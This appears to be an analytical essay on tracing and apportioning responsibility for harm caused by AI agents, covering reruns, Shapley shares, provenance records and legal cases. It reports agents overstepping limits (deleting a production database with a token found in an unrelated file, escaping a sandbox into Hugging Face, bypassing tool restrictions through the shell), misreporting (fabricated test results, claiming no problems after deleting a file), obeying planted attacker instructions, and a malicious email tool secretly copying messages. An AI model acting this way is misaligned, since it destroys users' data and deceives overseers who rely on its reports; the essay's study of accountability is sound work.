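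People do seem to scrutinise some requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts. A plan contains more to disagree with, but it also gives the user more to judge than a bare command does. Operators could therefore try having the agent ask for approval of a whole plan, then interrupt the user only for irreversible steps.

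The rule for imperfect checks also applies to approval. Suppose asking for approval costs $20 in delay and interruption, and the harm would cost $1,500. If the reviewer catches 45% of unsafe requests, as with the conventional prompt above, asking is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds 3.0%. At the 13.6% catch rate among Anthropic's paid testers, the threshold is 9.8%, and at the 5% rate after fifty prompts it is 27%. An operator can measure the catch rate by occasionally showing reviewers a dangerous request that the harness will never run.

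## Tracing a harmful outcome to its causes

Suppose the checks fail. A bookkeeping firm runs an agent for the freelance designer, and the agent calls `archive_invoices`, a tool described as "Moves paid invoices to the archive". The tool deletes the invoices instead, and the designer loses 300 records. The tool has a preview option that lists what will happen to each invoice, but the agent didn't use it. The firm had also given the agent an access key that allowed deletion, although the agent usually only read and created invoices.

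The false description, the skipped preview and the broad key all look like causes. An investigator can test each one by rerunning the episode without it, if somebody kept the evidence.

### Saving the evidence

Before anyone repairs the damage, the investigator should save:

- the tool description exactly as the agent received it
- the call, with its inputs
- the result
- the state of the system before and after the call

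The description may be different a week later, since providers can change a tool without changing its version number. The result can't substitute for the two states either. Railway, which hosts software and databases, has a command, `volumeDelete`, that deletes a volume (a disk holding a customer's data). In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a post on Railway's forum, a user describes a case where the command returned "true" but the volume was still there, which the user discovered only by listing the volumes afterwards. In an incident described below, the same command removed a company's production database.

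A rerun also needs the user's request, the system prompt, the conversation so far, and the model's version and settings. Where possible, the investigator should copy the tool's code, because a provider can withdraw it.

### Rerunning with one change

The investigator restores the earlier state in a sandbox and repeats the episode, first unchanged and then with one element changed. For the lost invoices, one version would have an accurate description, another a harness that always runs the preview first, and a third a key without deletion rights. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define the quantity that such reruns estimate. The causal contribution of party $p$ to a harm $\omega$ is

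$$\kappa(p, \omega) = P(\omega \text{ in the original run}) - P(\omega \text{ in the run without } p\text{'s decisions}).$$

For the second probability, the investigator removes or neutralises that party's decisions relevant to the harm and keeps everything else the same as far as possible. If the harm is certain with the broad key and impossible without it, the firm's contribution is 1.

Testing the key takes only one or two reruns, because a working billing service blocks an unauthorised deletion every time. The description and the preview are harder to test because they affect the outcome through the model's choices, which vary between runs. If the agent deletes the invoices in 40% of unchanged runs, then even after a change that has no effect, a single rerun will be harmless 60% of the time.

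Twenty runs of each version may not be enough either. Suppose the agent deletes the invoices in 8 of 20 unchanged runs and in 3 of 20 runs with an accurate description. The difference is 25 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 52, so the accurate description may have had no effect. If the true rates were 40% and 15%, the investigator would need about 50 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

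Rare harm may not reappear when the investigator reruns the agent. If it occurs in 2% of runs, there is a 67% chance that twenty unchanged reruns will all be harmless, so that result doesn't show that the original report was wrong. The investigator can also restart the agent just before the harmful call, where the harm is probably more frequent. But this tests only the final decision and can't show whether an earlier message led the agent to the wrong tool.

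Changing one element at a time also misses causes that can substitute for each other. If the agent's working folder contained a second key with deletion rights, removing either key alone might change nothing, and both would appear harmless. The investigator should therefore try removing similar elements together.

### Causes in 290 public reports

Combinations of causes are common in practice. Zhong and colleagues classified the causes in their 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, which date from February 2024 to March 2026. A report could have several causes:

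| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), failure to follow the user's instructions (56), obeying instructions planted by an attacker (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrails that failed (147), access policies too rigid for the task (130) |
| User review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), prompts that didn't explain the effect (31) |

Since 168 and 218 add up to 386, at least 96 of the reports involved both the model and the harness. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools but not the shell. For example, an agent that couldn't read a file with the built-in tool could print it with a shell command. Either a more obedient model or a stricter harness might have prevented that.

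Assigning each report to a category takes some judgement about what caused the harm. In 28 reports, an instruction had dropped out of the model's context when a long session was shortened. Zhong and colleagues attribute these to the model, but one could as easily blame the harness, since a model can't follow an instruction it no longer has. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. The labels are based on what people wrote, not on rerunning the episodes.

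The team also recorded how the agent reacted in the 207 reports that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In 68% of the cases where the reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for instance by making up test results. One agent erased a file and immediately afterwards reported that no problems had occurred.

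Users have little reason to report a file that an agent deleted but then noticed and restored, so the 68% is probably too high as a rate for all damage. Quiet leaks are probably underrepresented because the people affected often don't notice them. In the 8% of cases where the affected user never noticed, security researchers made the reports. Of the 290 reports, 205 were GitHub issues, which people generally file with a product's developers, and this may have raised the count for harnesses.

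Companies' own disclosures provide little of the missing information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The 290 reports are good evidence of how causes combine, but they can't show how often agents do damage.

### An email tool that copied every message

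In September 2025, someone published a package named `postmark-mcp` on npm, a software registry. It let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. From version 1.0.16, its `sendEmail` tool also sent a blind copy of each message to an outside address.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, which shows what an agent received. The tool had a name and eight inputs, such as the recipient, the subject and the text, each with a short explanation. It had no prose description and no input for blind copies. After sending, it returned "Email sent successfully!" with a message number, the recipient and the subject. This response was accurate but did not reveal the blind copy.

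An agent limited to the package's own tools could check almost nothing. One tool reported delivery statistics, but only as totals, without recipients. An agent that could open files on the same computer could have read the code, which contained the extra address in plain text on one line. The operator had better options. Checking Postmark's email logs could have revealed the blind copies, and asking Postmark about the package would have exposed the impersonation. Postmark says it was not involved with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident.

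The cause is unusually easy to isolate because that line was the only notable difference Snyk found between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. An investigator could send one message with each version to a test mail server and compare the recipients. Recording only the version number would have been misleading, because the package file inside version 1.0.18 still listed the version as 1.0.14, a harmless release, and the server reported its version to agents as 1.0.0.

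The scale of the theft remains uncertain. Koi, the security company that discovered the copying, estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going to the outside address, but called this a guess. It assumed that a fifth of the tool's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads, but this doesn't show how many people used the tool.

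Koi also warned that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious. Here the harmless period was apparently about two days, since ThaiCERT dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The publisher's reason for adding the line is unknown. Koi asked and got no answer, and says the publisher then deleted the package. Installed copies kept running after the deletion. Without Snyk's copy of the code, it would have been much harder to establish what agents had been shown.

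### A production database deleted in nine seconds

The tool in the second incident did what its documentation promised, but the agent was wrong about what the tool would affect. In April 2026, an agent (the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing routine work in the staging environment, a test copy, of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the customer's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a `volumeDelete` command. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

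Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warns that the command "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". The same page describes queries that list a project's volumes and show a volume in a specific environment. The agent could have used these queries, which change nothing, to check what it was about to delete, or it could have asked the user.

When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had neither checked the volume nor read the documentation. A log of its calls could confirm whether it looked anything up. Its account of what it believed is much weaker evidence, because it was written afterward, in reply to a question that presupposed a mistake. Investigators could test that account in reruns by telling the agent, just before the command, which environment the volume belonged to. If the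 agent then stopped, a mistaken belief about scope would be a plausible cause.

The agent also said it had broken its safety rules, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code. Deleting a volume through Railway's interface arguably violates the spirit of that rule, though not its wording. Crane adds that the project had its own rules.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account, which differs from Crane's on several points:

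| Question | Crane, for the customer | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have been narrower? | No, every token had full access | Yes, down to one project or environment, but this one covered the whole account |
| Did the customer know how much the token allowed? | No, and nothing warned of it | The setup process didn't make the right choice obvious |
| Were there other backups? | Railway's volume backups were in the deleted volume, and the newest recoverable one was three months old | Railway also kept backups off-site |
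| What happened to the data? | Three months of it was missing | Railway recovered all of it |

Crane wrote before the recovery, which explains the last difference and perhaps part of the one about backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had also made the backups look unavailable. The disagreement about tokens matters more for blame. If narrower tokens existed, the customer could have prevented the deletion, but only if they had recognised a choice that Railway admits it presented badly.

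Some of the causes can be identified without rerunning a model. If the token had been limited to staging, the request should have failed. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, while the command deleted them at once, so the same mistake made through the dashboard would have been reversible. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the company has since changed the command to match the dashboard. It is still uncertain how often the agent would have made the same choice, and whether a different model or clearer rules would have stopped it.

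Agents have misjudged scope in other ways. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarises a case from September 2026 in which an agent rebuilding a test environment treated links to other folders as ordinary folders. It followed them into the live project and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes.

### Three necessary causes and three equal shares

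Finding the causes doesn't show how to divide the blame among them. For the lost invoices, suppose reruns show that the harm always occurs when the false description, the skipped preview and the broad key are all present, and never when any one is missing. Each factor is then a necessary cause.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a standard way of dividing a joint result in 1953. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each factor with the average change it makes. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of harm when only the factors in $S$ are present, and let $n$ be the total number of factors. The share of factor $i$ is

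$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here the harm appears only when the last of the three factors is added. The factors can be added in six orders, and each comes last in two of them, so each gets one third.

These thirds are the same whether the provider's description was a typing error, an outdated sentence or a deliberate trick, and whether the firm issued the broad key out of carelessness or because the billing service offered no other kind. The calculation does not use these facts, although most people would change their view of who is to blame after learning them.

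The shares also depend on which causes the investigator counts. Suppose the loss could only happen because the firm had switched off backups. With four necessary causes, each gets a quarter, and the firm's total rises from a third to a half. The loss also depended on the designer keeping invoices in that system, which was equally necessary and nobody's fault. Leaving that out is reasonable, but it is already a judgement about blame.

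It is also not obvious who is responsible for the skipped preview. The agent's developer could have built the harness to require previews, and the firm could have instructed the agent to use them. If the investigator attributes the skipped preview to the firm, the firm is responsible for two thirds of the harm under the original calculation.

Better measurements change the shares but don't remove these problems. Suppose the agent misreads the preview in 40% of runs and deletes the invoices anyway. Shapley's method then gives the description and the key 40% each and the skipped preview 20%. Dividing in proportion to Hu and colleagues' causal contributions, which are now 1, 1 and 0.6, gives about 38%, 38% and 23%, so the shares still depend on the method even when the facts are the same.

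### Records for later attribution

Hu and colleagues propose that developers and operators build record-keeping into an agent system from the start, because ordinary logs leave out much of what an investigator needs. They call these records *provenance*. Applied to the lost invoices, the main ones would be:

| Record | Question it helps answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies or maintains each component | Whose decision does a rerun change? | The billing service wrote the description, and the firm issued the key |
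| How the components depend on each other | Which elements are worth changing? | The tool can delete only what the key allows |
| Calls, results, permissions and states at each step | Would the harm have happened without this decision? | The agent never requested a preview |
| What each party knew or should have known, with dates | Could the party have foreseen the harm? | An earlier customer had reported deleted invoices |
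| Duties and limits agreed before deployment | Who was supposed to prevent it? | The firm had promised to review bulk changes |

Evidence of what each party knew is the easiest to lose, because it dates from before anything went wrong. In the PocketOS case, a saved copy of Railway's token page from when Crane used it would help settle whether the customer should have known how much the token allowed. Hu and colleagues judge knowledge by what a reasonably informed party in that role should have anticipated, so that nobody benefits from keeping poor records.

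They want to use these records to calculate a responsibility share $\rho$ between 0 and 1 for each party. A party's share is proportional to its causal contribution if it could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, such as standards bodies.

Reruns can estimate causal contributions and documents can show what a party knew, but the formula fixes only the ratios between the parties' shares. For three necessary and foreseeable causes, it allows a third each with nothing for institutions, or a tenth each with 70% for institutions. It also fails when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Suppose two parties had each issued a key that was enough for the deletion. Removing either party's decision would not have prevented it, so both parties' contributions, and therefore their shares, would be zero.

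Hu and colleagues also divide responsibility into dimensions such as standards, regulation and professionalism. A party's total is then a weighted sum,

$$\rho(p, \omega) = \sum_k w_k\, R[p, \omega, d_k],$$

where $R$ is the party's responsibility on dimension $d_k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that dimension. People have to supply the weights, and their judgement also goes into the values of $R$. Suppose they agree on these values for the lost invoices:

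| Party | Standards | Professionalism | Total if standards count for 80% | Total if professionalism counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Agent developer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bookkeeping firm | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Changing the weights moves the largest share from the tool provider to the firm, even though the facts of the incident are the same. The definitions do not ensure that either set of totals matches the shares calculated from causal contributions.

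The paper's experiments don't supply the missing evidence. Hu and colleagues trained monitors on agents' logs from four benchmarks, and the monitors were much better than chance at recognising runs that would fail. One warning sign in web-browsing tasks was a badly aimed search, with a risk score of 0.51. They interpret this as a sign that a skill developer (someone who writes add-on abilities for agents) failed to set limits on searching. But the score shows only that runs with such searches often fail. To estimate the developer's contribution, researchers would have to repeat the runs with those limits and see whether fewer failed.

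Hu and colleagues accept that the weights express values people will disagree about, and they see making this disagreement visible as an advantage of their method. They want the parties to set and record the weights before deployment. This would stop each party from choosing weights after the harm to suit its own case, though it wouldn't make the weights correct.

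## Deciding who is responsible for the harm

Reruns can show that the false description, the skipped preview and the broad key were each necessary for the loss of the designer's 300 invoices, but they cannot show whether anyone did wrong. That depends on what the billing service, the agent's developer and the bookkeeping firm knew or could have found out, and on what they owed the designer.

Several parties can plausibly be responsible for one incident. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's mail server at someone else's request. The fault might lie with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't set up access controls, the developers whose framework gave the agent unrestricted shell access, or the company that trained the model. The paper adds that psychologists study how people assign blame, philosophers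 study how people should assign it, and lawyers study how courts settle fault, and their answers can differ.

### When ignorance is an excuse

Moral philosophers usually hold that ignorance excuses someone who does harm, unless the person is to blame for being ignorant. If a nurse injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabeled the vial, she has an excuse. A nurse who makes the same mistake because she didn't read a correct label has none, although she knew no more than the first nurse about what was in the syringe. If the label is smudged, the nurse can tell that she doesn't know what the vial contains, so injecting it anyway is reckless.

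The invoices could have been lost in the same three ways. In each version below, the designer asks the firm's agent to archive last year's paid invoices, the agent skips the preview and calls the billing service's tool, and the tool permanently deletes 300 records.

| Version | Tool name | Prose description | What the agent could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | `archive_invoices` | "Moves paid invoices to the archive" | Nothing that suggested deletion |
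| Vague | `clear_invoices` | "Clears paid invoices" | That the tool might delete them |
| Accurate but disregarded | `delete_invoices` | "Permanently deletes paid invoices" | That the invoices would be gone |

It is often hard to say when ignorance is blameworthy. Suppose the firm never checked the billing service's tools because nobody there realised that a tool description could be wrong. That is also ignorance, so we have to ask whether the firm is to blame for it, then why nobody had looked into the matter, and so on. Some philosophers conclude that blame requires somebody to have knowingly taken a risk at some point, which would make blameworthy ignorance rare. Others reply that people can be at fault for failing to notice something if they had the ability and a fair opportunity to notice it. Under negligence law, too, the standard is what a reasonable person would have noticed, and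 no conscious decision is required. That standard suits companies better, because several employees may each know some of the relevant facts without any of them having decided anything.

Nobody can check everything they are told. Relying on someone's word is reasonable when the speaker is in a position to know, nothing suggests a mistake, and checking would take more effort than the stakes justify. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied a similar standard in a small-claims case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. It also linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule there.

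To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal found all of this. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another wasn't. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

In the version of the lost invoices case with the false description, the billing service was likewise in the best position to know what its own tool did. It also falsely described the action as archiving, which sounds harmless and reversible, so a preview would have seemed hardly worth the extra call. The provider is therefore partly responsible for the skipped preview.

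This excuse works better for the single call than for the firm's whole set-up. The firm couldn't know that this description was false, but it could know that some descriptions are, since in the largest study about one tool in ten didn't match its description. It would be unreasonable to expect a bookkeeping firm to verify every sentence about every tool, but reasonable to expect it to keep backups and issue keys with narrow permissions, because those precautions work whichever description is false.

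Another difference from Air Canada is that Moffatt read the chatbot's answer himself, while probably only the agent, and nobody at the firm, read the tool's description. When a human employee learns something on the job, the law usually treats the employer as knowing it too. If the same rule held for AI agents, the firm could claim in the false version that it had reasonably relied on the description. The same rule would also require the firm to accept, in the accurate version, that it had received the warning.

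### The firm and the designer who delegated

The firm chose the agent, gave it the key, earned money from its work and knew how much the invoices mattered. The billing service and the agent's developer each knew only part of that. In the law on people who act for others, a principal who carelessly selects, trains, supervises or otherwise controls an agent is liable for the resulting harm, according to an authoritative American summary that Kolt (2025) discusses in *Governing AI Agents*. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy or supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, the firm would be responsible for the broad key and the missing backups in all three versions.

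The firm can reply that delegation is pointless if it has to repeat the agent's work. It can also say that it had no control over the call, which happened in seconds with no employee watching. Kolt warns against giving that second argument much weight. If liability depended on how closely an operator controls an agent, operators could escape it by controlling their agents less. It is better to ask whether the firm delegated carefully, considering what it allowed the agent to do, what it had tested, and what would happen after a mistake.

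The designer is much harder to blame, having given an innocuous instruction and probably never heard of the tool. Blame would be easier to justify if the designer had approved the call after seeing "This permanently deletes 300 invoices". A prompt that showed only the tool's name would tell the designer nothing new, so clicking "allow" shouldn't shift much responsibility. The designer has also already borne the loss, so holding the designer responsible would mean that nobody else has to pay.

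### The provider that misdescribed its tool

The billing service wrote the description, had the code, and knew that agents would choose tools by reading such descriptions. In the false version it has hardly any excuse, unless the mistake came from somewhere it couldn't reasonably have checked, such as a faulty software kit. In the vague version it is also at fault, though less so. An agent usually has nobody at the service to ask what "clears" means, whereas a human customer might have asked support. In the accurate version the service gave fair warning, but it could still be criticised for deleting records immediately instead of holding them for a few days, as Railway now does with deleted volumes.

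Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, puts much more of the responsibility on the receiving side. Burgess applies Promise Theory, an account of how independent parties cooperate. Its basic rule is that nobody can make a promise on someone else's behalf. A provider can promise a service but can't make anyone accept it. The receiver can refuse, look for a second source or ignore the reply. From this Burgess derives the *Downstream Principle*, which holds that whoever is furthest along the chain has the power to choose and so is responsible for the choice. If a tool returns a deceptive result, the AI agent is responsible for rejecting it.

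Burgess uses "AI agent" to mean the software that coordinates the model and the tools, which is roughly the harness. The owner of this software is ultimately responsible for it, and the end user has final responsibility for using the whole chain. Accepting the provider's terms also makes the user responsible for safe use, except for serious bugs.

The argument is partly right. A provider may be careless, bankrupt or malicious, as the publisher of `postmark-mcp` apparently was, and then only the recipients can protect themselves. They can also compare sources, which the provider can't do for them. But applying the argument to opaque tools raises three problems.

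An agent may have no evidence that a tool's result is false. It can't have a duty to reject a false result that looks the same as a true one, although its owner may have a duty to build in a check that would tell them apart. Rejecting a result also doesn't undo what the tool did. If `archive_invoices` deletes the invoices and returns "300 invoices archived", they are still gone even if the agent doesn't believe the result.

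The third problem is cost. If 400 firms use the billing service and each spends 200 euros checking what this tool does, together they spend 80,000 euros to find a mistake the provider could correct by rewriting one sentence. A rule that put all responsibility on the receivers would give the provider little reason to fix the mistake.

Burgess qualifies the Downstream Principle. A provider remains responsible if it makes less than its best effort to keep its advertised promises, and evidence of negligent policies can shift the blame. "Moves paid invoices to the archive" is an advertised promise, so even on this view the provider could bear much of the blame in the false version. In the vague version, the blame would fall mainly on those who chose to use a tool that promised so little.

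### The developer that could have built in checks

The developer could have protected every customer by making the harness require a preview whenever a tool offers one and isn't marked read-only. The preview would have revealed the deletion in all three versions. The case against the developer is strongest in the accurate version, because the information was available and the developer's own product didn't use it. It is stronger still if the developer's tests had already shown the agent skipping precautions. The developer could foresee a harm that turned up in 5 of 32 test runs. A developer shouldn't be better off for not running such tests, so the standard has to include what reasonable testing would have found.

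Developers have serious arguments against being held responsible. A general-purpose agent may meet thousands of tools that its developer has never seen, many of which have no preview. Confirmation prompts slow users down, and users approve nearly all of them. Some failures, such as a duplicate payment when a request is delivered twice, would occur even with the most careful agent possible.

This last point is a problem for any rule based on fault. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents harm outsiders. If everyone has been careful and the harm happens anyway, nobody was negligent, and the injured person gets nothing. One remedy is strict liability, under which a party pays for certain harms whether or not it was careless. Developers would then include the expected cost in their prices. That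 can be a fair way to pay for accidents, but the payment wouldn't show that the developer had done anything wrong.

A standard of care can also have unwanted effects on what developers build. Agency law expects more of people with special skills, so a specialised bookkeeping agent might have to meet a higher standard than a general one doing the same work. Kolt worries that large developers would then leave specialised agents to smaller companies that produce less safe ones.

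### Dividing by ability to prevent and to pay

Kolt proposes dividing liability according to how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to put things right afterwards. The evidence would include each party's access to safety tests, its power to change the agent's design or operation, and its technical and financial means. Culpability would not be the main criterion, because if it were, everyone involved could blame the agent's autonomy.

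For the lost invoices, the answers might look like this:

| Party | False | Vague | Accurate but disregarded | Able to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing service | Could correct the sentence | Could add a few words | Could make deletion reversible | Usually |
| Agent developer | Could require previews | Could require previews | Could require previews or train the agent to heed warnings | Usually |
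| Bookkeeping firm | Could keep backups and issue a narrower key | Same | Same | Perhaps, with insurance |
| Designer | Could do very little | Same | Same | Has already borne the loss |

This approach puts pressure on people who can help prevent the next harm, and it avoids long disputes about what anyone had in mind. But the party best able to prevent a harm may not be the one best able to pay for it. The publisher of `postmark-mcp` could have prevented the theft of every email, but victims may never find that person or recover anything. Postmark itself had more money but hadn't published the package.

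A wealthy developer might also object that it is paying for somebody else's typing error. That is a fair complaint about blame, but Kolt's aims are to compensate the injured and encourage caution, and the developer's wealth matters for compensation. The objection is stronger when applied to incentives, because the billing service has less reason to correct its descriptions if the developer always pays. The developer therefore needs a right to recover money from a careless provider. The designer would then be paid quickly, and the two companies could argue about fault afterwards.

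### Whether the agent itself can be responsible

In the false version, the agent would have an excuse even if agents could be responsible for what they do. The accurate version is a harder case because the agent had the words "permanently deletes" in front of it when it called the tool.

People normally blame someone only if that person understood what they were doing and could have acted on a reason to stop. Current agents don't clearly meet these conditions. The tests of computer-using agents showed that a model can answer "stop" when asked about an action, yet carry out the same action during a task. The agent may be like a person who knows better and does it anyway, or it might have no settled view of the action, in which case it may not be something that can be blamed.

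Even if the agent could be blameworthy, it has no money, and nobody can sue it under current law. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that American law treats an AI system as property, without rights or duties. Withdrawing or retraining the model might prevent later harm, but it would not compensate the designer. If a court held the agent 40% responsible and nobody had to pay that share, the designer would recover only 60% of the loss. Companies would then have a reason to describe their agents as independent. So a person or company needs to pay for the agent's share of the fault, if it has one.

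Air Canada argued for something close to the opposite rule, saying it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

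Mukherjee and Chang would let courts speak of an AI system's agency as a *legal fiction*, an assumption that courts adopt for a practical purpose without believing it. Courts already do this when they treat a company as a person. The purpose here would be to trace human fault. A court would examine how the system pursued its goal, what it predicted and what safeguards it had, as stand-ins for intent, foresight and the standard of care respectively. It would then work out how the choices of developers, deployers and users led to that behaviour. The AI system would gain no rights and bear no liability.

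This would work fairly well for the accurate version. If the record shows that the agent read the warning, that nothing in the harness required a preview and that the firm had switched off confirmations, investigators can trace the deletion directly to decisions by the developer and the firm. The false version is harder because knowing that the agent expected harmless archiving doesn't tell investigators what the billing service knew. An agent's foresight is also a poor substitute for a person's, because the agent may have predicted the deletion in a step that no human saw, or may later describe a prediction that played no part in its choice. Investigators would still need the provider's bug reports and the developer's test results.

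Some of this could change as the technology develops. Burgess imagines the law treating an AI agent first as an artefact, later as a minor and eventually as a responsible individual. Treating the agent as a minor would still leave open who pays for the harm, since somebody would presumably have to answer for the agent.

### What the law provides in December 2026

The most detailed new rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products. They cover products that reach the EU market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", as some summaries still do, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* made the start a day earlier. Member states have until 9 December to write the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. An agent already on the market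 stays under the old rules unless it is later substantially modified, as Product Law Perspective (2026) explains.

The directive counts software as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. To decide this, a court must consider factors such as how the maker presented the product, its instructions, its foreseeable uses and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A false tool description could therefore help show that the tool is defective. If the description was accurate, the claim would more naturally be about the agent that disregarded it.

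The designer would probably still get nothing under this directive. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but only data "not used for professional purposes". Business invoices are professional data. A double card charge seems to fall outside too, since it involves no injury, damaged property or lost data. The designer would have to rely on contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. If an agent had deleted the designer's family photos instead, the directive could apply, with several consequences:

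- **Who pays.** The maker of a defective product is liable. So is the maker of a defective component, and the maker of the whole product shares that liability if it authorised the connection. An agent developer that ships a billing connector with its agent is thus more exposed than one whose customer added the connector later. The bookkeeping firm isn't a manufacturer unless it has substantially modified the product.
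- **How much each pays.** The injured person can claim the full amount from any one of the liable companies, which then settle the shares between themselves. A third party's contribution doesn't reduce the claim, although the injured person's own fault can.
- **Proof.** The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.
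- **Terms of use.** A company can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. A clause making customers use a tool at their own risk, on which Burgess puts some weight, would have no effect here.

A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. As methods for testing agents improve, that will become harder to prove.

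California has a much shorter rule. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or point to other people's fault.

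The firm and the developer therefore couldn't use the defence "the agent did it on its own" in any of the three versions. In the false version, both could still blame the billing service's description. The rule doesn't make anyone liable, and its wording appears not to cover some providers. A billing service whose tool is an ordinary script hasn't developed, modified or used the AI system, so it might still be able to blame the agent's autonomy.

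American courts have only begun to deal with AI agents. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Amazon had obtained a temporary order to stop Perplexity's AI browser from shopping on Amazon's site for customers. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal hacking law because the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

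The ruling treats the person who gave the task as the one who acted, but it is not a general rule about harm. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the question was new and that the court decided it on the facts presented. The customers in that case had asked the agent to use Amazon, whereas the designer never asked for a deletion.

Hacking law helps even less when nobody asked for the harmful act. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general view that this probably didn't violate the federal statute, because the statute requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. By the end of September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI was legally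 unsettled (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but experts doubt that existing law covers such agents, and members of Congress are drafting bills (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

### How people assign blame

Judges and jurors have their own intuitions about these cases, which may differ from all the positions above. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, measured such intuitions in five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a short story in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the outcome, how much it was to blame and how able it was to foresee the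 outcome. They also judged how likely the outcome would have been without each party. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100.

In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money and the system decides by itself to hack accounts. Fifty participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. Later experiments varied who chose the hacking and swapped the human and the AI:

| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
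|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

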